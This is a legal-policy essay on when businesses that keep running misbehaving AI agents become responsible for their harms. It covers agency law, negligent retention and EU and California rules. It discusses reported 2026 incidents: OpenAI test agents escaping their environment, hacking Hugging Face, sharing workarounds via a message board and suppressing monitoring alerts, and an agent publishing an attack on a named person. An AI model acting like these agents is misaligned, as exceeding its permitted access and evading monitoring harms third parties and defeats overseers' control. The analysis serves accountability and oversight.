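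Agilent, the technology company sued in *Delfino v. Agilent Technologies, Inc* (California Court of Appeal, 2006), responded much better to its warning. In July 2002, the FBI told the company that it was investigating emails an employee might have sent. Agilent traced the logins to Cameron Moore's computer, questioned him and warned him sternly. Moore denied using its systems to send threats. The FBI gave no details of the messages, and Agilent didn't learn what they contained until April 2003. It then questioned Moore again, suspended him when he admitted sending some from work, and dismissed him eight days later.

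The court found no evidence of ratification, which was one of several reasons Agilent won. Agilent had kept Moore for nine months after the FBI's first call, but for most of that time it didn't know the facts that would have made keeping him look like approval.

An employer can even promote the person who caused the harm without endorsing the act that caused it. In *Baptist v. Robinson* (2006, full text on Justia), an assistant winemaker took one of his employer's bins without permission to carry grapes for his own wine, and failed to secure it on his truck. After the resulting accident, the winery did not discipline him, and it later made him a sales manager. The injured people argued that the winery had ratified his private winemaking. The court replied that winemaking was not misconduct, and that nobody claimed the winery had approved of the unsecured bin. The winery had also told him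 to stop making his own wine there. By the same reasoning, an owner who praises her agent's fast invoicing has not approved of its debits.

California courts have been less consistent about how certain the employer must be. Proskauer's *Ventura v. ABM Indus., Inc., 2012 WL 6636255 (Cal. Ct. App. 2012)* (2013) describes a janitor who won $100,000 after alleging harassment and violence by her supervisor. Her employer argued that the judge should have told the jury that a disputed allegation does not amount to actual knowledge. The appeal court saw no error in leaving this out, according to the state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025).

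In 2025 another panel took a stricter view in *Montes v. SPS Technologies*. Horvitz & Levy's *Employer's failure to terminate alleged harasser is not sufficient evidence of ratification* (2025) reports that ratification required the employer to know the allegations were true. *Montes* was about punitive damages, which are harder to win, and it is not precedent in California because it is unpublished.

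This disagreement should matter less for AI agents, because the owner can check the complaint against her ledger and bank statement in a few minutes, while an employer often has only one person's word against another's.

It is also unclear whether a person can ratify an act by doing nothing. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve". Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, draws a broader rule from 15 Supreme Court cases. Under this rule, a person who knows the material facts can ratify an act by trying to take advantage of it or by waiting too long to disown it. The rule suits contracts, where the other side needs to know promptly whether there is a deal, but it is harsher on an owner who spends a week looking for a replacement agent.

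When a deployer leaves an agent running after it wrongly debits a customer's account, her decision is weak evidence that she approved of the debit if she also apologised, refunded the customer and tried to fix the fault. It is much stronger evidence if she read his complaint, saw that he was right and told him that the debit would stand.

### Keeping the money

California's instruction allows a jury to infer approval if the defendant voluntarily keeps the benefits of an unauthorised act after learning of it. If the owner knows that the customer owed nothing and keeps his £3,000, she can hardly claim to have disowned the debit. The customer could also recover the money as an unjust gain, without proving what she thought.

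However, keeping money does not always amount to approval. DeMott discusses a Colorado client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the proceeds. The client got $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping that money. The court refused to decide this without more facts, since he had not agreed in writing that accepting the fund's money would approve the settlement.

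The agent's useful work is also different from the proceeds of its misconduct. The owner can benefit from having her suppliers paid on time without approving of the debits. The two are harder to separate in an AI laboratory. If agents earned rewards in training by cheating, the model the developer keeps is partly a product of that cheating.

### Software is not a legal agent

Ratification applies to acts done by a person. Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law that a program is not an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. A court could therefore apply ratification to an AI agent only by analogy.

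One answer is that the analogy is unnecessary. If the agent is a tool, the firm itself took the £3,000, as it would have through a faulty till, and has no one else's act to ratify. This is probably the simplest view of the payment, but it leaves out the firm's state of mind. Nobody there had decided to take money from someone who owed nothing.

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, such as how much discretion an agent has and when it should consult its user. This approach doesn't require the software to be a legal agent. He also warns that monitoring and other conventional remedies may fail with agents that work at great speed and scale. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes that the law treat an algorithm like an employee if a company controls it and benefits from it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions,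 so the law should hold the people who use them to objective standards of behaviour.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to vicarious liability as the main basis for claims against developers. He would let a jury consider a negligence claim without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or a crime.

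An injured customer will usually do better with a negligence claim than with one based on ratification. The analogy to ratification is most useful when a deployer learns about a particular act and openly stands by it. If the owner tells the first customer that the firm is keeping his money, it makes sense to treat the debit as her decision from then on, regardless of the agent's legal status.

### Keeping someone known to be unfit

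Negligent retention means carelessly keeping a worker who is unfit for the job. The court in *Delfino* explained that an employer is liable if it knew or should have known that employing the person created a particular risk of harm, and the harm then occurred. The employer is liable for its own carelessness, whether or not it approved of what the worker did. The court also quoted an older Restatement rule on the careless use of "improper persons or instrumentalities", which suggests that the same principle can cover a tool.

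The claim covers only harm that better supervision or dismissal would have prevented. The plaintiffs in *Delfino* failed partly because they had no evidence that Moore used Agilent's computers to threaten them after Agilent first warned him. Similarly, the customer who lost £2,000 could complain that the owner had kept the agent, but the customer who lost £3,000 would have to find fault with how she set up the agent or supervised it earlier.

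When a deployer keeps using an AI agent, it is less obvious what the deployer has retained. An agent may run as hundreds of separate copies, and the copy that did wrong may stop when its task ends. The deployer could then say that any copy it ran later was a new agent that had done nothing wrong.

A case about a California psychiatric hospital suggests why that defence should fail. An employee sexually assaulted patients, and the jury attributed 65% of the fault to the two companies that ran the hospital. The appeal court remarked that if he had not been the perpetrator, "it would have been someone else" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2022). It blamed the way the companies ran the hospital, which replacing one employee would not have fixed. Likewise, starting a fresh copy of the same model with the same tools and instructions changes nothing important. The court upheld the patients' award but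 ordered a new trial on ratification and vicarious liability (Mealey's, 2022).

Keeping an unfit worker can also lead to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code generally protects employers from punitive damages for an employee's acts. Horvitz & Levy's *Hur v. Lee* (2009) summarises two of the exceptions, which apply when the employer authorised or ratified the misconduct, or knowingly retained an unfit employee. For the second, the statute also requires "conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".

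In *Weeks v. Baker & McKenzie* (1998), a law firm had kept a partner despite earlier complaints that he harassed women. After he harassed a secretary, a jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $6.9 million in punitive damages against the firm. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award.

At a corporation, the knowledge and disregard must belong to an officer, a director or a "managing agent". In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a managing agent's decisions must ultimately determine company policy, and that the power to hire and fire is not enough. Horvitz & Levy describe a later case in which Rite Aid kept a store manager after his misconduct but avoided punitive damages because nobody senior enough had ratified the misconduct.

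An AI agent is not an "employee", so section 3294(b) does not strictly apply to it. A customer could instead seek punitive damages under section 3294 for the deployer's own conscious disregard of her rights. The owner is senior enough for their disregard to count as the deployer's, but an engineer on weekend duty at a large company almost certainly is not.

### When inaction becomes an institution's decision

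Some US laws don't make an institution liable just because its employee did wrong. Courts applying these laws use the standard of deliberate indifference to decide when an institution's failure to act is its own wrong.

In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), a pupil whose teacher had sexually abused her sued the school district under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The Supreme Court held that the district was liable only if an official with power to correct the problem actually knew about the misconduct and responded with deliberate indifference. The principal had heard from other parents about the teacher's inappropriate remarks in class, but not about the abuse, so the district won. The Court wanted a district's liability to rest on "its own official decision" and not on a teacher's independent actions.

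In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), officers had not called for medical help for a woman who repeatedly slumped to the floor at a police station. The Court held that a city is liable for poor police training only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to the rights of the people the police deal with. A city might meet that standard if its officers violated rights so often that the need for more training was plainly obvious.

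*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how hard it can be to prove such a pattern. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors hid a blood test that would have helped him. A jury awarded him $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. State courts had reversed four earlier convictions because the same office had withheld evidence, but the majority thought those cases too different to put the office on notice, since none involved withheld scientific or physical evidence.

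That reading of the pattern seems too narrow. An office that has wrongly hidden evidence four times has good reason to check what else it is hiding. A deployer could make the same argument after each incident, saying that the last agent escaped through the software store and this one through a web browser.

*Connick* also repeated a more useful principle from an earlier case, that policymakers may be deliberately indifferent if they show "continued adherence to an approach that they know or should know has failed". This describes the owner well if she responds to every wrongful debit by adding another line to the agent's instructions.

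These rules apply to schools that take federal money and to local governments, so they would not cover a private firm. They might cover a city that used an AI agent to decide housing claims. Their reasoning is relevant to any deployer, because it explains how an institution can be responsible for a wrong as its own act without approving of it.

### The animal whose habits you know

In *May v. Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit a woman, and its keeper argued that she had not accused him of carelessness. The English court held that she didn't need to, because the wrong was keeping an animal he knew to be dangerous, and he did so at his own risk.

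American courts apply the same rule to pets and livestock in general, not only to dogs that bite. The dangerous tendency must be abnormal for the animal's kind, and the keeper is strictly liable only for physical harm that results from that tendency. The animal need not have hurt anyone already, so an owner whose dog has lunged at visitors has had enough warning. But an owner who knows only that her dog bites isn't strictly liable when someone trips over it.

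Deployers can object that every model misbehaves sometimes, so an owner's agent may not have an abnormal tendency to do wrong. This objection has some force if the agent rarely misbehaves, but very little if it misbehaves far more often than other agents or keeps making the same mistake in the owner's office.

The objection could also hurt deployers. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable even for its first attack, because tigers as a species are dangerous. If deployers persuaded courts that every agent was unavoidably dangerous, they might likewise be held liable for harm that an agent caused before any warning sign.

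Courts are unlikely to apply the animal rule directly to the owner's agent, because the rule covers physical harm, not lost money. It is also severe, since even excellent precautions are no defence. But it shows that the law can hold a keeper responsible for continuing to keep an animal, even though keeping it has never implied approval of its attacks.

### Can accepting a risk amount to approval?

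Philosophers of complicity ask when one person shares the blame for another's wrong. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. His examples include the bombing of Dresden, where each airman added very little to the destruction but intentionally took part in the raid.

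On this view, accepting a risk of wrongful debits does not by itself make the owner complicit in them, because she is taking part in collecting real debts and the wrongful debits are a failure of that plan. But if she works out that most customers never notice, and that the agent brings in more than it costs in refunds, the wrongful debits have become part of how the firm makes money. If she keeps the agent for that reason, it is fair to say she approves of them, even if she never says so.

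Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower standard in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), arguing that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They distinguish this from condoning, which means overlooking a wrong that has already happened. The owner may condone the first debit by ignoring it, but she contributes to the second by letting the agent keep its access to her customers' accounts.

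These books are about people who help other people, and an AI agent may have no purpose for its owner to share, but they still help to distinguish accepting a risk from approving of the act. Accepting the risk amounts to approval only when the act serves the owner's reason for continuing to run the agent. Accepting it without approving can be just as blameworthy, because a customer loses the same £2,000 whether the owner wanted the money or only tolerated the theft.

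Lepora and Goodin's work is also useful for thinking about deployers who keep running an agent because other people rely on it. They discuss the aid organisations that fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, even though some of the killers controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Leaving would have hurt innocent people. Lepora and Goodin hold that an organisation could be complicit and still be right to stay.

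A hospital might face a similar choice if its agent made errors in some drug orders but stopping it would delay all of them. Continuing for a night while pharmacists checked every order could well be right. The hospital would still owe something to any patient the agent harmed, and its excuse for continuing would weaken each day it put off arranging a substitute.

### A test for endorsement

The following test is a synthesis of these rules and arguments, and no court or legislature has adopted it. It treats continuing to run an agent as endorsement if five conditions are met:

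1. The deployer knows the material facts about what the agent did, or knows that it has only part of the story and goes ahead anyway.
2. Somebody who knows those facts has the power to stop the agent or get it stopped.
3. That person has had enough time to act.
4. The deployer has not made a change that, on what it knew, could reasonably be expected to prevent a repeat.
5. The deployer keeps using the agent for the same purpose as before.

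If a deployer meets all five conditions of this test and the agent later commits a similar wrong, the deployer should answer for that later wrong as its own decision. It should answer for the original wrong in the same way only if it also approved of that wrong or knowingly kept the proceeds. A deployer that doesn't meet all five conditions may still be negligent.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. Judging a repair by what the owner knew when she made it avoids two problems. If courts judged it by its result, every failed repair would count as endorsement, and deployers would gain little by trying. If any repair were enough, she could add a sentence to the agent's instructions each week for a year and never count as endorsing what it did. Judging by what she knew also means that her second attempt has to be better than her first, because she has learned that the first didn't work.

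The fifth condition allows for research. A deployer may have to run a faulty agent again to find out what went wrong, and it would be perverse to call that endorsement. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may already discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. But the run has to be set up as research. The owner could run her agent on copies of old invoices, without access to the bank. Leaving it connected to customers' accounts would not qualify, even if she says she is observing it, because she would still be using it to collect debts.

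### OpenAI's restart in July

OpenAI clearly met two of the conditions when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026. It was using the agents for the same purpose as before, to measure what they could do, rather than to study their escape. It also had time, since the tests had been off for two days and no hospital or customer was waiting for them.

Knowledge is harder to establish, because the leaders of the response say they didn't know about the message board. The board was a material fact because it let agents share ways around a repair. On-call staff had known since 27 June that agents were exchanging messages, but under the reasoning in *Gebser*, that isn't enough unless the information reached someone who could have stopped the restart.

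OpenAI had also closed the software flaw and rebuilt the store. The repair soon failed, but it was a serious one for people who thought they were dealing with an ordinary flaw. The main weakness in OpenAI's response was that it restarted the tests without the monitoring it already used elsewhere. This is hard to defend, because the responders had just learned that agents had been inside the store unnoticed.

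On the public evidence, the restart was probably careless but was not an endorsement. This conclusion would change if messages showed that someone with authority over the restart knew about the board, or went ahead to keep to the schedule despite doubting that the repair would hold.

The decision on 27 June is closer to endorsement in one way, because the staff let the test continue without repairing anything. But they apparently didn't know about the takeover of the store, and it isn't clear whether they had the authority to stop the test.

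### The person behind MJ Rathbun

The anonymous deployer of MJ Rathbun fits the test much better. This person knew about the attack on Scott Shambaugh, had sole control of the agent and left it on. We don't know exactly when they learned of the attack, but they had time to read the reaction to it and tell the agent to be more professional.

That instruction was the only change the deployer described making in response, and it was a poor one. An obvious precaution would have been to require approval before the agent published anything else about a named person. The agent kept submitting code to other projects, which was the purpose of the original experiment.

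The deployer therefore endorsed the agent's conduct in the sense that they accepted the risk of another attack. The published accounts contain no evidence of a second attack in the six days before the agent stopped, so the deployer may have no later wrong to answer for. The agent's apology may also have given the deployer some reason to think the reprimand had worked, though an agent's apology is weak evidence of how it will act next time.

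The deployer denied ordering the first attack, and a reprimand suggests that they disapproved of it. Ratification would be an awkward fit in any case, because the agent published under its own name and did not claim to speak for anyone.

The post itself could be a better basis for a claim if it was defamatory, but no court has decided whether it was. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote an insulting message about a woman on the toilet wall of a California tavern. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, and the bartender said he would when he got around to it. It was still there that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owner had republished the message by leaving it up. On that reasoning, the deployer's responsibility for the post would depend less on what they thought of it than on how long they left it online after reading it.

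## What does present law require of deployers, and what do the pending lawsuits argue?

Courts would have to extend these older rules to cover an AI agent, but a few newer laws deal with AI directly. The clearest is Article 26 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which will require some deployers to stop using a system once they have reason to think it is dangerous. It does not apply until December 2027. The United States has no general federal law on when a deployer must stop an agent, so people who object to OpenAI's conduct have sued under California laws on hacking, nuisance and unfair business practices.

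### Europe's duty to suspend

Article 26 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a classification that depends mostly on what the system is used for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams, but not collecting trade debts. The owner of the building-materials firm would therefore have no duties under Article 26 for the agent that took the £3,000, even if her firm were in the EU. She would have those duties if she used the same software to shortlist applicants for a warehouse job.

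The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision with a short summary, lists what she would then have to do. She must follow the supplier's instructions and appoint someone with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. She must monitor it and keep any logs under her control for at least six months. If she has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, she must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

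"Reason to consider" is a low threshold. A deployer can meet it without knowing, or even believing, that the system is dangerous. If her files contain a credible complaint that the agent rejects every applicant over 50, she may have to suspend it even if nobody at the firm has drawn the obvious conclusion. It doesn't matter whether she approved of the rejections. This standard is close to constructive knowledge and far easier to prove than willful blindness.

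The duty has gaps, though. The deployer must keep the logs, but Article 26 doesn't expressly require her to read them, and it ties her monitoring to the supplier's instructions, under which she may have to do very little. The duty to suspend use also concerns risks that arise when she follows those instructions. If she has ignored them, she has breached a different part of the article, and the text doesn't plainly require her to stop, although a regulator would surely expect her to.

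A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider (the company that supplies the system under its own name), and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer must meet these deadlines itself only if it can't reach the provider.

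Because the reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of an incident, a deployer that waits two weeks to pass on a complaint may leave the provider one day to report. Until the provider has told the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it to change the system in a way that could hamper an investigation of the causes. A repair can remove evidence, as when OpenAI rebuilt the software store in July 2026 and also wiped the message board its agents had been using.

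None of the duties in Article 26 applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

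### Agents that never leave the laboratory

Even once Article 26 takes effect, it will probably not cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Pistillo reads the Act as excluding pure research, and testing a model's hacking skills is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but only for models they have placed on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes does not count as placed on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights. OpenAI described the main model in the July attack as a prototype that it never meant to release. Hacking another company arguably affects people's rights, but it is odd that the duty to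 report should depend on that.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, partly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The law's incident-reporting rules are much narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception indicates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This requirement does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether that exclusion would apply to ExploitGym, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but, as the broadcaster KQED pointed out, had not told them to break into another company's servers.

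### What the new product rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer must pay if its defective product causes harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive also makes it easier for an injured person to get evidence from the manufacturer and, in some cases, lets courts presume the product was defective.

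A business that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, so the directive usually places no liability on a deployer, however many warnings it has ignored. A deployer could become liable if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control, because it then counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A company that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. This could cover a developer running its own agents, although the directive applies only if someone has put the product on the market or into service.

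The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not for purely financial loss. A customer whose bank account is £3,000 short would get nothing, and neither would a company like Hugging Face. Both would have to rely on national laws about negligence or unjust gains. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, including claims against deployers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

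### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers both developers and deployers. The quotations are from the text of the section as reproduced in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI incidents.

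The section removes a defense, but it doesn't make anyone liable. A customer who sues the building-materials firm for negligence must still prove that the owner took too little care and that this caused the loss. The owner may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the debit, that something else caused it, or that others share the blame, such as the software company that changed the model without telling her.

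The banned argument is close to the permitted one. "The agent decided to do it by itself" is no defence, but "I had no reason to expect that the agent would do it" may be. Warnings matter more under this law because the owner's main remaining argument is that she couldn't have foreseen what the agent did, and the first complaint greatly weakens it. She could plausibly say that the January debit surprised her, but not that a similar debit in March did.

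### Colorado and Congress

Colorado came closest to a general American law on deployers. Its 2024 AI Act would have required them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A deployer that discovered such discrimination would have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. After businesses objected to the cost, Colorado delayed the Act, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law focused on notifying people of automated decisions that affect them. Neither version would do much to prevent an agent from taking money from the wrong customer or breaking into a server.

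Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Deployers would face the same liability mainly if they had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The owner did neither, so the bill would not cover her fault, which was leaving the agent on.

Few laws are aimed at deployers, so older, broader statutes matter more. Three lawsuits filed in San Francisco between September and November 2026 test how broadly California's older statutes apply. No court has yet tried the plaintiffs' allegations.

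### LASST v. OpenAI: who has to know?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which makes it an offence to access another's computer, or cause someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". Under California criminal law, a person acts knowingly if she knows the relevant facts, even if she doesn't know that her conduct is illegal. LASST must therefore show that somebody knew the agents were accessing computers without permission.

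The lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

Bot Mutiny reports that LASST quotes one agent calling the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and cites METR's finding that some agents reasoned that their actions were out of scope and unethical. But the statute punishes a "person" who acts knowingly, and an agent is not a person.

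LASST relies on section 1714.46 to answer the objection that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. The section answers that objection, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's knowledge, which is part of what LASST has to prove rather than a defence for OpenAI to raise. A court could go further and hold that a company that can't separate itself from its agents knew whatever they knew. That seems unlikely, because the section lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which would make little sense if the law treated the company as knowing everything its agents had worked out.

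LASST's stronger argument is about OpenAI's staff. It relies on what the agents had already done in May and June, and on OpenAI's decision to restart the tests in July without its usual filters. Because the statute applies to "any" computer, LASST doesn't need to show that any of the staff had Hugging Face specifically in mind.

Yet these warnings don't quite show that OpenAI knew its agents were inside other people's computers. The network that the agents were scanning on 27 June was OpenAI's own. The internet access that a team saw in May broke OpenAI's rules, but an agent that reads a public website has the site's permission to do so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit claims that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok". That would be good evidence of recklessness, but the statute requires knowledge.

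Other incidents could provide the missing evidence that OpenAI knew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, notes that LASST also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public software repository, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These came to light only after July. If internal messages show that someone at OpenAI knew in May or June about the RubyGems attack, LASST will have much better evidence that the company knowingly let its agents into other people's systems. If nobody knew, the claim depends on willful blindness, for which the public evidence is weak.

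LASST has a second argument that does not require proving what OpenAI knew. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful only if it breaks another law, in this case the computer crime law, which requires knowledge. But a court can find a practice unfair even if it breaks no other law, and without deciding what the defendant knew or intended, so LASST could win on this argument even if it loses on hacking. According to Lotz, LASST argues that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is unfair.

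### Can a nonprofit sue over someone else's servers?

LASST also has to explain why it is suing when Hugging Face has not. Under the computer-crime law, only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can claim compensation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not sued, and that LASST went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

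A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the challenged practice cost it money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports counting that time as a loss. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies, but it required that time to be separate from the work of preparing the lawsuit.

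OpenAI may well reply that briefing people about dangerous AI is LASST's ordinary work. The doctors' association existed to represent doctors and had to put off other work to deal with Aetna, whereas a group that campaigns about AI safety would have been giving briefings that summer anyway. To answer that, LASST needs records of the work its staff put off.

The remedy is also a problem. LASST asks for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from, among other things, "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI already has this obligation, but the order would let a judge punish a breach as contempt of court. Because the order covers only knowing access, it would do little about an attack that nobody at the company noticed. An order to monitor every test, or to stop one after a certain kind of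 alert, would be more useful.

OpenAI has not explained its defence in any detail. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California v. OpenAI: a danger to the public

California's case, filed on 16 November, depends much less on what individual employees knew. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

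That phrase covers both staff who saw a warning sign and carried on, which may be reckless, and staff who missed it, which is at most negligent. Neither of Bonta's claims clearly requires him to choose between the two yet.

One claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Careless conduct can generally be enough for liability. But in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held that makers of lead paint were liable only because they had promoted it for use in homes when they actually knew, and not just should have known, that this was dangerous.

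OpenAI will probably argue that the stricter rule applies to it too, but the reasons for requiring actual knowledge are weaker in its case. The paint companies had sold a lawful product that other people put on their walls decades earlier, while OpenAI's agents were running on its own systems and it could have stopped them.

Bonta has also prepared for the stricter rule by alleging that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The knowledge he alleges differs from what LASST has to prove. He says OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that it was testing them without adequate safeguards or oversight, and that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI admits that it left out the filters. It is harder to establish that OpenAI knew the test environment was inadequate, although by 5 July the security team had seen agents take over that environment.

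The absence of monitoring helps Bonta's case but hurts LASST's, because it makes it harder to show that anybody knew what was happening. Bonta emphasises that OpenAI says it learned about its loss of control only days later, after hearing from Hugging Face, although OpenAI's technical report describes its monitoring slightly more favourably.

The hardest part of the nuisance claim may be showing that the nuisance was public, which means it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. In July the agents attacked one company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

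Bonta answers that the attack was one of many. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It isn't yet clear what happened in the 80-plus cases. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the Guardian, which reported the figure, did not describe them. If most were agents briefly reaching a harmless website, they would add little to his case, but if ten were attacks like the one in July, they would probably settle the matter.

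Some of Bonta's evidence dates from after the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The report is relevant because the state wants the court to end a continuing danger, and OpenAI will say that its new safeguards have already done so. What the company has learned since July is the best evidence on that question, though it can't prove that OpenAI ignored anything in July.

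### What OpenAI told the public

Bonta's other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, and one part of it concerns OpenAI's public statements more than its agents. He alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured people that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. A business statement breaks this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state needn't prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive, or that the statement led to the attack.

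This looks like the easiest claim to prove, because OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not use its monitoring software on these tests. Much still depends on exactly what the company said. A promise to monitor all its testing would be false, but a court may find a statement that it took monitoring seriously too vague to mislead anyone.

This claim should interest ordinary deployers too. If the building-materials firm says on its website that a manager approves every debit, and the owner learns from the first complaint that the agent has been inventing approvals, the statement misleads every customer who reads it afterwards. She would have to correct it even if she had a good reason to keep the agent running.

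The law allows only public prosecutors to seek penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations that Bonta has sued, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting statements to the public could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices he objects to.

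Pusateri, quoted by Boone, responds that the state seems to be singling OpenAI out for a problem that "has been identified by every major AI lab". He also lists what the company has done since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. His first point may win some sympathy, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems too. But it is a poor defence to a claim that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

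The new safeguards are a better argument, but they mostly matter to what the court should order now. They don't affect whether OpenAI was at fault in July.

The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal records through the court, and those records could show what the staff who let the test continue on 27 June had heard about the events in May.

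### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their lawyers include Whitmer and Gerstein Harrow, the firm that represents LASST in its own case.

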